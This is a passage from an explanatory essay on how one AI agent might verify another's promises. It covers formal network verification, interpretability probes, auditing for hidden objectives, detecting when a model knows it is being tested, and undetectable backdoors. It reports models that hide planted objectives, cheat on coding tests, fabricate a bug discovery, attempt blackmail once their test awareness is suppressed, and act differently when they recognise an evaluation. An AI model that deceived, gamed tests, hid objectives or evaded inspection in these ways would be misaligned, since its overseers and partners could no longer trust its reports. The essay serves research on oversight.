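|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct scores in a region of flight situations | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label if every pixel changes slightly | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label if every pixel changes slightly | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
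| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label if selected pixels change slightly | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG16 is by far the largest network here, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties allow only one pixel to change. When the input can vary so little, most units stay either on or off, so the verifier has few units to split into on and off cases.

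The transformers matter more for AI agents because language models are transformers. A transformer has a step called attention, which sets how much each part of the input draws on the other parts. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so the ranges widen quickly. The competition's transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. Even so, α,β-CROWN did not settle 77 of the 200 problems. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. But the designers had removed most problems with counterexamples, so false proofs might go undetected, and the organisers penalised ten of ACT's results elsewhere in the competition.

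*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on attention in the first layer of an actual language model, GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. The bounds hold in small neighbourhoods around five sample inputs, and computing them takes about a second per sample. The method extends to the second of GPT-2's twelve layers. These results are far from guaranteeing which words GPT-2 will produce, and current language models can have thousands of times as many weights.

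An AI agent might at least be able to build its own verifier. Researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to create Vibecheck in two months, and it took second place in the competition. But verifiers can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of problems whose designers hid counterexamples from the standard search method. A simple tool that relied on this method found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. α,β-CROWN also received its only penalty of the competition on this set.

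Rounding is also a problem. Many verifiers use exact arithmetic in their analysis, but computers round numbers, so the two can give different answers close to a boundary. A dishonest agent might be able to exploit the difference. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that other software can check. That would suit commitments well, since the committing agent could do the computationally demanding search and the inspecting agent would only have to check the proof.

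### Turning a promise into a formula

Even a perfect verifier needs a precise statement to prove. Suppose the eastern agent's network took only two numbers, the gauge reading g and a signal c that is 1 if the western agent has committed, and returned the volume to pump. The promise would then be easy to write down: for every g, if c = 1, the volume is at most half. If the network were as small as the ones in ACAS Xu, current tools could probably prove or disprove this in seconds.

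The input set for a language-model agent would have to include every text that tells the agent that the western agent has committed, along with any instructions, memories and irrelevant messages that surround that news. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of only ten fragments. A verifier that can only run the model would, in the worst case, have to try every text in the set. To avoid this, it needs a compact description of the set, such as a grammar, and nobody has a grammar for all the ways of saying that the western agent has committed.

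One substitute is to describe a region around known examples. In the competition's text problems, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 weights takes 30 of these numbers as input. One of the network's tasks is to recognise when someone is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The designers generated paraphrases of each sentence and drew the smallest box around them in the 30-dimensional space of inputs. The verifier had to show that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. However, many points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and a paraphrase that the designers didn't think of may lie outside it.

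Another substitute is to let a second network generate the inputs. In a set of 60 problems about aircraft taxiing, one network turns the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings into a camera image, and another network steers from that image. Several tools settled all 60. The proofs cover every image the generating network can produce from values in the given ranges, which may not include everything a real camera would show.

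The output is no easier to specify. Whether the command "open valve 2 to 40%" takes half the water depends on the valve and the water level in the reservoir. A proof would need a model of both, and would be only as reliable as that model. The competition includes small control systems of this kind, with models of how the system moves built into the network.

A promise between agents may also depend on what both networks do. The competition's new specification language can express properties that involve several networks, which should help with conditional promises. But someone still has to write the condition as a formula, and an agent could satisfy the formula while breaking the intended agreement.

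### What undecidability rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The result, known as Rice's theorem, builds on Alan Turing's earlier proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Rice's theorem doesn't show that verifying an AI agent is impossible in principle, because it only rules out an algorithm that works for every program.

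The theorem doesn't apply to a single run of a fixed network. The run takes a fixed number of steps, and a computer stores each input in a finite number of bits, so an algorithm with unlimited time could find out what the network will do by trying every input. For the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, at 32 bits each, that would take 2¹⁶⁰ runs, or about 10⁴⁸. That is far too many to try, but good verifiers find the answer in seconds.

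An agent that runs its network in a loop and has unlimited memory may be able to carry out any computation. Predicting its behavior can then raise questions like the halting problem, and no general method can answer all of them. For example, the agent could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and drain the reservoir if it finds one. Nobody knows whether such a number exists. The question becomes finite again if the agent has a fixed memory or a deadline. If the agreement covers only tonight, the agent can take only a limited number of steps before morning.

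Even without a deadline, Rice's theorem doesn't prevent proofs about particular agents. An inspecting agent can insist on a proof, as DupocBot does, and accept that it will lose deals with some honest agents whose behaviour is too hard to prove.

### Shorter proofs and simpler networks

A proof can be much shorter if someone understands how the network works. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. The obvious proof runs the network on every input, which for four numbers from 0 to 63 means 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. Someone who knows that attention picks out the largest number and a later step copies it to the output can instead check that the weights do both well enough. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method and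 lists Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as later examples. A program takes the weights and an explanation of the network, and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. More faithful explanations give shorter proofs and better guarantees.

Gross and colleagues used one-layer transformers that contained only attention. Their main obstacle was that an explanation never accounts for the weights exactly. The remainder looks like noise, and the proof has to assume that it does as much damage as possible at each step. These worst-case assumptions add up and weaken the guarantee. The researchers suggest that future work might estimate the typical damage instead. But an inspecting agent that fears a hidden exception can't rely on such an estimate, because someone could hide one in the remainder. A guarantee of average accuracy has a similar weakness. A network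 that is provably right on 99.9% of 16.8 million inputs may still be wrong on almost 17,000 of them.

Developers can also train networks to be easy to verify, but this makes them less capable. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, ordinary networks label well over 95% of the pictures correctly. Ladner and colleagues report that one network trained to be easy to verify labels 83.5% correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, its label is provably correct however the pixels are changed, as long as none changes by more than 2/255 of its full range. A network trained to withstand changes four times as large labels 57.2% correctly, and its label is provably correct under those changes for 35.5%. Even with these networks, about 5% of 60,000 verification attempts were unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

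Some network structures make verification easier. Two-level lattice networks are an example, and the largest in the competition has 67 million weights, many of them zero. Several tools settled all 32 problems about these networks, but each network takes only two numbers and returns one. For language models, a more natural idea is to limit how much a small change in the input can change the output. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that such limits would prevent the sharp attention a model needs to follow an algorithm, and notes that the guarantees become looser with every layer.

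### Proving a filter instead

The eastern agent could leave its large network as it is and put a small filter between the network and the pumps. Let L be the agreed half of the water and v the amount pumped so far tonight. When the network orders an amount a, the filter lets the order through only if v + a ≤ L. The amount v starts at 0, which is within the limit. An order that passes keeps v within the limit, and a blocked order leaves v unchanged. So v never exceeds L, whatever the network orders and however long it runs.

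This proof takes a few lines and doesn't involve the weights. Its main drawback is that it covers only orders that go through the filter, so the network could still persuade a human operator to open a sluice gate. The filter would also block a sensible exception, such as drawing extra water to fight a fire, unless both agents had thought of it beforehand.

Many promises can't be checked with a running total either. Enforcing a promise not to mislead the other side would require a filter that understands language. That filter would probably be another neural network, which would bring back the problem of specifying its inputs. The competition's robot-question and medical text classifiers are meant for this kind of filtering. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems about them, but in 662 of these it found a point in the box that the network classified wrongly.

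Where a simple filter is enough, the western agent needs to know that every pump is connected to the filter and that nobody will remove the filter before morning, but it doesn't need to see the eastern agent's weights.

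## Can one AI read another's intentions in its weights?

No simple filter can enforce a promise to negotiate in good faith, so the western agent would have to understand the eastern agent's network well enough to judge what that agent will do. Post-hoc interpretability aims to provide that understanding. Researchers have used it to find some objectives they had planted in language models, but they have had much less success at predicting what a model will choose.

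### The dispute

Leskelä's survey, which also appeared on LessWrong as *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, distinguishes interpreting an agent from predicting it. Someone might understand how an agent reaches its decisions and still be unable to simulate or verify what it will do in a particular bargaining situation. Leskelä considered this kind of transparency especially implausible when one agent is much more capable than the other, and possibly when they are adversaries.

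There is a good case for this doubt, because a bargain often depends on a single choice in a situation that has never come up before, and even an accurate general picture of an agent can be wrong about one choice. Leskelä notes that a local blind spot in the inspector might be enough for the other agent to hide its intentions, even if the two are equal overall.

A reader who commented on the post was more optimistic, and thought it at least somewhat likely that one very large neural network could verify another's commitment by default, because scrutinising a network may be easier than hiding intentions in it. The inspector might not need much information about the other network's training. One argument for this view is that the inspecting agent has every number that shapes the network's response. If the network would drain the reservoir because it expects to get away with it, something in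 its computation has to reflect that expectation, and the inspector can look for it with methods that the network's makers never prepared for.

In 2023 a critic compared agents reading each other's code to people trying to coordinate using each other's brain scans. A scan may well contain relevant information, but nobody can tell from it whether someone will keep a promise next month. The comparison somewhat understates the access that weights give, since a scan records only some of the brain's activity, at low resolution, while the weights are the whole network. But an agent with complete access still needs a method for predicting behavior from the weights.

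### What the methods read

If a network forms intentions at all, it forms them while running on some input, so they can't be read from the weights file alone. Another AI would have to choose an input, run the network on it and interpret its activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes. A language model has a list of activations for each word or word fragment at every layer. A model with 14 billion weights might have 48 layers and 5,120 numbers in each list.

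The simplest method is a linear probe. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a version that subtracts the average activations for honest texts from the average for deceptive ones. This gives a direction w, and the probe scores new activations by multiplying them by w number by number and adding the results. Suppose there are only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for lies and (1, 2) for honest statements. Then w = (2, −1), and the averages score 5 and 0. With a threshold halfway between them, at 2.5, activations of (2.5, 1) score 4 and count as a lie. The western agent could apply such a probe while the eastern agent's network writes its promise. But someone has to supply labelled examples first, and a probe can pick up information that the network encodes but doesn't use.

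A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers don't have to decide beforehand what to look for, because they label each feature afterward by looking at the texts that activate it most. Circuit tracing then estimates how much each feature contributed to the output on a given input. Ideally, it would show whether the network takes half the water because the western agent has committed or because a supervisor is watching.

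Another approach compares the network with an earlier version of itself. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) run both versions on 10,000 passages of web text, average the differences between their activations at the first few positions, and translate the result into words. If someone had retrained the eastern agent yesterday to drain the reservoir, those words might relate to water or cheating. This method requires a genuine earlier version, which the western agent may be unable to get.

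An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain English. The western agent could ask it whether the network is planning to take more than half, but the oracle might make up an answer.

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change in the activations at one layer changes the final layer's activations, at the same position in the text and at later ones. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gave them a matrix J for each layer. To read new activations h, they compute

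scores = W · norm(J h),

where norm rescales the numbers and W is the matrix that the network itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for every word. The top words are those that h makes the model more inclined to say, now or later. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and often produces nonsense at earlier layers. The Jacobian lens requires the weights and some ordinary text, but no training data from the model, which supports the optimistic commenter on that point.

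### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers usually test such methods by giving a model a secret and checking whether an auditor can find it. In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues used a model that exploited supposed biases in the scoring systems used to train it, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and concealed that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that searched for this hidden objective found it.

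Human teams can't play the same game twice, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave it 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They had also trained the models not to confess. The investigator searched each model 16 times with each set of tools, without seeing the training data. It made ten guesses at the end of each search, and the search counted as a success if any of them was right.

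It succeeded in 35.5% of searches using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the target model's internals. This tool used another model to write the openings of many different texts, which the target then continued outside its usual chat format.

White-box tools, which read or change activations, helped much less. Their effect depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the model to hide it.

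| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to hide it | Change in success rate with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Examples of not confessing | +6.7 points |
| Conversations showing it | Examples of not confessing | about +1 point |
| Documents describing it | Examples, plus penalties for confessing | −3.5 points |
| Conversations showing it | Examples, plus penalties for confessing | −3.8 points |

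The tools can reduce success by distracting the investigator. For example, one tool pushed the target's activations towards honesty, but the target often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the investigator then followed these false leads.

One of the 14 behaviours resembles a promise that holds only for some partners. The model gives researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback and behaves normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped to find this behaviour. Several of the tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, which probably didn't trigger it. Making the model write the user's side of the conversation worked, because it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 searches of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

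So the weights may be useful even to an inspector who can't interpret them. Many chat services don't let customers make the model write the user's messages or continue raw text, but anyone who has the weights can do both. The western agent also has an easier task than this investigator, because it knows which promise it cares about. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis was much easier than coming up with the right one. In one case, the investigator was studying a model that secretly tailored its code to pass specific tests. A sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator saw this but asked generic questions about coding.

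Gurnee and colleagues studied the same model as Marks and colleagues and got better results from its activations. At the start of the model's answers, "reward" and "bias" were consistently among the top 25 words of the Jacobian lens, even when the question was 17 times 23. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective, and neither appeared with the logit lens in the model that had it. However, the researchers already knew the objective. An auditor with no hypothesis might have ignored the two words, since they appeared among others such as "chat" and "assistant".

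They also examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. They asked it for ordinary code, such as a program to check credit-card numbers, and forced its answer to begin with "I". The lens then showed words like "fake", "secretly" and "trick", which almost never appeared for a version without the relevant training. The lens showed no sign of this on prompts unrelated to coding, so an inspector would have had to ask about coding to find it.

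### Catching a lie

The western agent could use a probe to test whether the eastern agent is lying when it makes its promise, rather than search for any hidden objective. Such probes often score well. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports that a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979, which means that it scored a random deceptive case above a random neutral one about 98% of the time. But when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 56.8% of the deceptive cases, and at 1% it caught 18.9%.

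If the probe catches 56.8% of liars, a liar passes with probability f = 0.432. Whether that is low enough to deter disguise depends on the payoffs. With the standard payoffs, f must be at most half the rate at which honest agents pass. In a single-turn negotiation, honest agents pass 98% of the time, so the limit is 0.49 and the probe narrowly meets it. Over 20 turns, if false alarms are independent, an honest agent passes only 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% of the time. The limit then falls to 0.33, which is below f, so inspection no longer deters disguise.

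This probe also read a different network from the one that was deceiving. Gemini wrote the deceptive transcripts, and the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed them. The probe therefore detected deception that a second model could recognise from the transcripts, which doesn't require access to Gemini's weights.

Other work shows how much probes depend on their training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that a probe trained on bare factual statements can struggle in conversation. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and finds none that works well for every type of deception, though matching the probe to the type helps considerably. Matching could suit an inspecting agent that knows which type of deception to look for. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, largely overcame probes' fragility by training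 on more varied styles of text, and reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on styles the probe hadn't seen.

It is harder to check whether a probe detects strategic deception, the kind that matters most here. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers can't currently do this for any detector. A detector trained on simpler lies may also work on strategic deception, but the western agent would need evidence of that before risking its water on the result.

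### An intention now and a choice later

Even a perfect lie detector would not protect the western agent if the eastern agent later changed its mind. Suppose the eastern agent promises at noon to take half the water and means it. At midnight it receives a forecast of a much longer dry season, reconsiders and drains the reservoir. An inspection at noon would have found no lie and no plan to break the promise. The western agent needs to know what the network will choose after reading any forecast it might receive, including ones that nobody has written yet.

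Language models can form decisions late in their reasoning. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) had a model with 14 billion weights play 250 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against opponents with fixed strategies. The model reasoned in writing before each move. After every sentence, the researchers interrupted it, asked what it would do and read the probabilities of its answers. Its view of the opponent often settled early, after 29% of the reasoning against an opponent that always defects and 40% against one that always cooperates. Its own choice typically settled only after 98% of the reasoning.

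In one of these games, the model cooperated for seven rounds with an opponent that always cooperated, then defected for the remaining 23. In early rounds, the model sometimes didn't recognise the opponent's strategy, and its probability of defecting after reasoning was then only 10–20%. An inspector who read its state at that stage would have found a cooperative player. The defection came from a general tendency to exploit anyone who turns out to be exploitable.

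An inspector could also make the opposite mistake and predict harm that the model doesn't go on to do. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional job with access to a company's email. The model read that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Before it had written a word, the Jacobian lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". Anyone predicting its choice from those words would have expected blackmail, but the model didn't attempt it in any of 180 runs.

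The lens had also shown "fake" and "fictional", and the researchers suspected that the model behaved well partly because it recognised a test. They removed the directions for such words from its activations and ran the scenario again. The model then attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%. Conversation alone could not have provided this evidence. This result is closer to what a commitment needs than the list of words was, because it shows how the model's choice changes when it no longer treats the situation as a test. However, it comes from one staged situation and an altered network.

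If the western agent knew that the network always pursues a certain goal, it could predict what the network would do in many situations that neither agent has met. The persistent "reward" and "bias" in the model from Marks and colleagues suggest that some objectives might be readable. But two agents with the same goal can act differently if they have different beliefs or if one reasons better.

### How well can the tools predict a choice?

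In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether an AI auditor could predict a model's decisions. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by secret rules, each using between one and four of an input's ten fields. In one scenario, the model decided whether to violate a safety policy, and its rule could depend on fields such as the level of oversight and whether logging was on. The auditor saw ten inputs with the model's decisions and had to predict the decisions on 90 others. Some auditors also got the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten inputs. None had the training data or could ask the model about further inputs.

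Only gradient-based tools reliably helped. Gradients measure how strongly the decision responds to small changes in each part of the input. The table shows the results for models that had no training in explaining themselves.

| Fields in the rule | Accuracy from ten examples alone | Accuracy with the best gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% |
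| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% |

With four fields, the auditors barely did better than always guessing the model's more common answer, which would be right 50–60% of the time. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected the input's content, such as which field was which, and contained little about whether a field affected the decision.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can improve an auditor's predictions of a model's next choice. If the tool provides I nats (natural units) of information about that choice beyond what the auditor already knows, it can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2). For example, 0.02 nats can raise it by at most ten percentage points. A tool that describes the network's present state perfectly but provides no further information about the choice cannot raise it at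 all.

The western agent would have one advantage over these auditors, since it could run the network as often as it liked. The tools' lead was largest, at about ten points, when auditors had only three examples, and it shrank when they had more. Looking inside the network therefore seems most useful when the inspector can't try many relevant situations, as is often true of a unique bargain.

Gradients were also better at showing which fields mattered than where the thresholds lay. Knowing which fields matter could be enough for a warning. If the eastern agent's pumping decision depends on whether anyone is keeping a log, the western agent might reasonably refuse a deal even without knowing exactly when the network would cheat.

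### Planted and natural objectives

Nearly all of these tests involve secrets that researchers planted, usually through a short course of extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training changes a small and interpretable part of what the network represents. A tendency that develops over all of training may be spread much more widely and be harder to find. It may also be inseparable from the network's useful abilities. For example, the eastern agent might drain the reservoir because it is good at noticing opportunities, which also makes it good at running pumps.

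Planted behaviours may also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that the original training had damaged them, so that they scored 85.7% as well as the unmodified model in general conversation. Retraining them with a gentler method repaired much of the damage. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing its secret rule. Some of the poor results in *Pando* may therefore come from damaged test models.

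Some evidence comes from misbehaviour that nobody planted. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested it on tasks that included finding a bug in an operating system's kernel. In one case the model failed to find one, inserted its own bug and decided to present it as a discovery. Gurnee and colleagues found "panic" in the lens at the point where the model changed course, and "fake" on the word "add", before its text mentioned any deception. This is encouraging for monitoring. But the researchers chose such cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often the lens misses something. The words also appeared as the model was making its decision, and the western agent needs the warning hours earlier to rely on a promise.

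### When both sides improve

The investigator in *AuditBench* was a small model that newer ones have since surpassed. Some of its failures came from ignoring useful tools, following false leads and missing the meaning of evidence it already had. More capable inspectors should make these mistakes less often.

They will probably gain less where the tool's output doesn't contain the answer. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent, Claude Code, spend 25.5 hours trying to improve on the best method in *Pando*. It tried 78 variants and gained one or two percentage points, mostly within the margin of error. The agent only refined existing methods, though a stronger one might invent a new kind.

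The inspected network may not become harder to read just because it is larger, since Kumar's probes worked about equally well on models with 4 billion and 27 billion weights. But a more capable agent can consider more circumstances when it decides, which makes its choice harder to predict from its state at noon. It may also do more without any readable deliberation. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that what their lens reads accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations, and they caution that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass it.

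If the inspected agent is trying to hide something, its growing abilities make the inspector's job harder. Leskelä considered how hard hiding is compared with detecting to be a fundamental question, and these experiments don't settle it. In *AuditBench*, training models to conceal better was enough to make white-box tools hinder inspectors on average instead of helping them, but the models didn't devise that concealment themselves.

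An honest agent can help its inspector by explaining its decisions. Some models in *Pando* had learned to explain their rules truthfully, and an auditor that read their explanations predicted 81.8% of their decisions, more than with any white-box tool. When the models had learned to give false explanations, an auditor that read them predicted 73.1%, slightly fewer than with the examples alone. The best gradient method still reached 78.7% with these models, and the false explanations didn't significantly mislead the auditor using it. An inspecting agent could therefore ask for an explanation and use gradients to check whether the fields named in it affect the decision. However, none of these models had also learned to fool the gradients.

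## Can testing a copy rule out a hidden exception?

An agent that can't interpret another agent's network can still run it. A reader of *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggested that two neural networks of about human-level intelligence could test each other this way. Neither could look at the other's workings and see that it "intends to kill me later", but each could simulate the other in invented situations, including some that offer a chance to betray, and see what it did.

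Testing a copy requires no theory of how the network works. The western agent in the reservoir example did roughly this when it ran several thousand simulated nights. How much it learned depends on some simple statistics and on whether the simulated nights were like the real one.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose the western agent makes the deal and takes only half the water, and the eastern network betrays it with probability q. On average, the western district gets (1 − q)R + qS. If the western agent refuses to deal, both agents pump as fast as they can and the district gets P. Dealing is at least as good as refusing if

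(1 − q)R + qS ≥ P, or q ≤ (R − P)/(R − S).

For the standard payoffs the limit is (3 − 1)/(3 − 0) = 2/3. The western agent can afford to deal with a network that betrays it more often than not, because betrayal leaves its district only one point worse off than having no deal. If betrayal would ruin the district, so that S is −997, the limit falls to 2/1000, or 0.002. (The earlier limit on disguises depended on how much the eastern agent could gain, while this one depends on how much the western district could lose.)

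Now suppose the western agent runs n independent tests and the copy never betrays it. A network with betrayal rate q passes all n tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the rate at which this probability is only 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the bound is about 3/n. The western agent needs about 1,500 clean tests to bring the bound down to 0.002. At the standard payoffs, three clean tests are enough, because a network that betrays two thirds of the time would pass all three with probability 1/27.

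Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even a fairly reliable one may betray during testing. A single betrayal raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and the western agent would then need a total of nearly 2,400 tests. The number of tests also grows with the possible loss. If R − S were a million instead of a thousand, the western agent would need 1.5 million tests without a betrayal, and each test may take hundreds of runs of the network.

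The bound applies only if tonight comes from the same pool of situations as the simulated nights and each test is drawn independently from that pool. Rewording one story 1,500 times doesn't produce 1,500 independent tests, because a network that behaves well in one version will probably behave well in the others.

The risk also depends on what determines tonight's gauge reading. Suppose there are a million possible readings and the network drains the reservoir at only one of them. Tests at 1,500 random readings will miss it 99.85% of the time. If the weather determines tonight's reading, the chance of betrayal is only one in a million. But if the eastern agent can tamper with the gauge, it can force the one reading that makes the network drain the reservoir. Random testing is therefore good protection against accidents that aren't too rare, but not against an opponent who chooses the input.

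### When the copy recognises a test

The copy may also behave well because it can tell that the night isn't real. Current language models are fairly good at telling tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models in several ways which kind each transcript was. The AUROC, the same measure as for the deception probes, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best, and models released since then may well do better. On a 2025 benchmark, the top score was 0.83 overall but 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, which are closer to what the western agent would be simulating.

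These figures measure what models can do when asked. They don't show that a model considers the question unprompted or changes its behaviour because of the answer. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, distinguishes detecting a test from acting differently because of it, and argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which was measured. Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence of models acting differently in a blackmail scenario, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved only after they suppressed its signs of regarding the situation as fictional.

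A model may detect a test without mentioning it in its answers. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They built a linear probe from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. In all six models, the probe distinguished real conversations from honesty-test questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But another model read 3,000 of each model's answers to the honesty test and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The probe's score for a question also poorly predicted whether the answer would mention a test.

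An AUROC of 0.7 is modest, and the probe may partly reflect differences in style between chat messages and test questions. Still, the western agent shouldn't assume the copy was fooled just because it didn't mention being tested. If the copy does mention it, the results may still be of little use. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often that the results would have been unreliable.

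The effect on the statistics is easy to calculate. Suppose the copy recognises a fraction d of the tests and always behaves well in those. A true betrayal rate of q then shows up in testing as only (1 − d)q, and the bound after n clean tests rises from 3/n to

3/((1 − d)n).

If the copy recognises nine tests in ten, the western agent needs 15,000 clean tests instead of 1,500, and if it recognises all of them, no number is enough. In practice d is unknown. The tests may also share a clue that lets the copy recognise every one, in which case running more doesn't help.

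Honest agents can also lose out when they recognize a simulation. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it can tell that its actions there have no consequences. An honest eastern network might drain a simulated reservoir for that reason, and the western agent would then refuse a deal that would have benefited both districts.

### Making tests harder to recognise

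A network can recognise a test only from its input, because it receives nothing else. If the western agent reproduced the input of a real night exactly, the copy would do what the original does, apart from any randomness in how the surrounding software picks words. The copy would also have some reason to keep its promise during a test, since it couldn't tell the test from a real night.

Making a test look like real use is hard, though. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in how much real conversations looked like tests came from which model had written the replies. Conversations with replies by Claude models generally looked more like real use, whichever model was judging. Replacing the last few replies with new ones from another model didn't remove the effect. So if the western agent invents the eastern agent's past conversations, its writing style may reveal the test. Starting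 from genuine logs would be better, but the western agent has to get those from the eastern agent.

An inspector with the weights can also try to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that small models rely mostly on a prompt's format, while the larger ones in the study relied more on its content. Editing the prompts and steering the activations together had an average "behavioral flip rate" of about 71% on 200 prompts that the models had readily recognised as tests, so a substantial share did not flip. Rewriting the prompts alone may be less effective, since *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found that signals of awareness survived it. Steering also changes the network, so the western agent would be observing a slightly different network from the one that will run the pumps.

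### A trigger that nobody would guess

An agent that wants its network to pass every test could give it a backdoor, which makes it betray only when the input includes a secret detail. The western agent can't put that detail into a simulation without knowing what it is, so the backdoor can stay hidden even if the network can't detect flaws in the simulation.

Testers can't realistically guess the trigger, even if it's only four word fragments long. At a billion tests a second, trying every such sequence from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about 200 years. Whoever trained the eastern agent's network could also have planted the backdoor without the agent's knowledge.

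An inspector with the weights can search more cleverly than by guessing, but in some cases no efficient search will find a hidden exception. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) for classifiers that give one of two answers, which could stand for "take half" and "take everything". A dishonest trainer returns a classifier and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can reverse the classifier's answer by changing the input very slightly. In the reservoir example, that might mean changing the last few digits of a gauge reading.

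The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size. The researchers proved two results, for inspectors with different kinds of access.

A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier, whatever the training method, that is undetectable to an inspector who can only send inputs and read the answers. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, an assumption that most of modern cryptography relies on. Even an inspector that has the weights can't find a single input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. So the western agent could not trigger the betrayal by testing its copy, however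 cleverly it chose the tests.

The western agent might still see that something is wrong and refuse the deal without learning what the trigger is. The researchers did not try to hide this first kind of backdoor from someone who reads the weights, although they thought hiding it might be possible in some cases.

The second result is much narrower. It covers inspectors that have the weights, the architecture and the training data, but it applies only to networks with a single hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. For one type of these networks, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. For another type, which uses ReLU units, the proof assumes that certain faint patterns in random data are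 hard to find. Under these assumptions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one.

Large language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, so the second result doesn't show that anyone could hide a backdoor in such a model from an inspector who has the weights. The researchers call the result a proof of concept and suspect that the approach extends to other networks.

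### Later results

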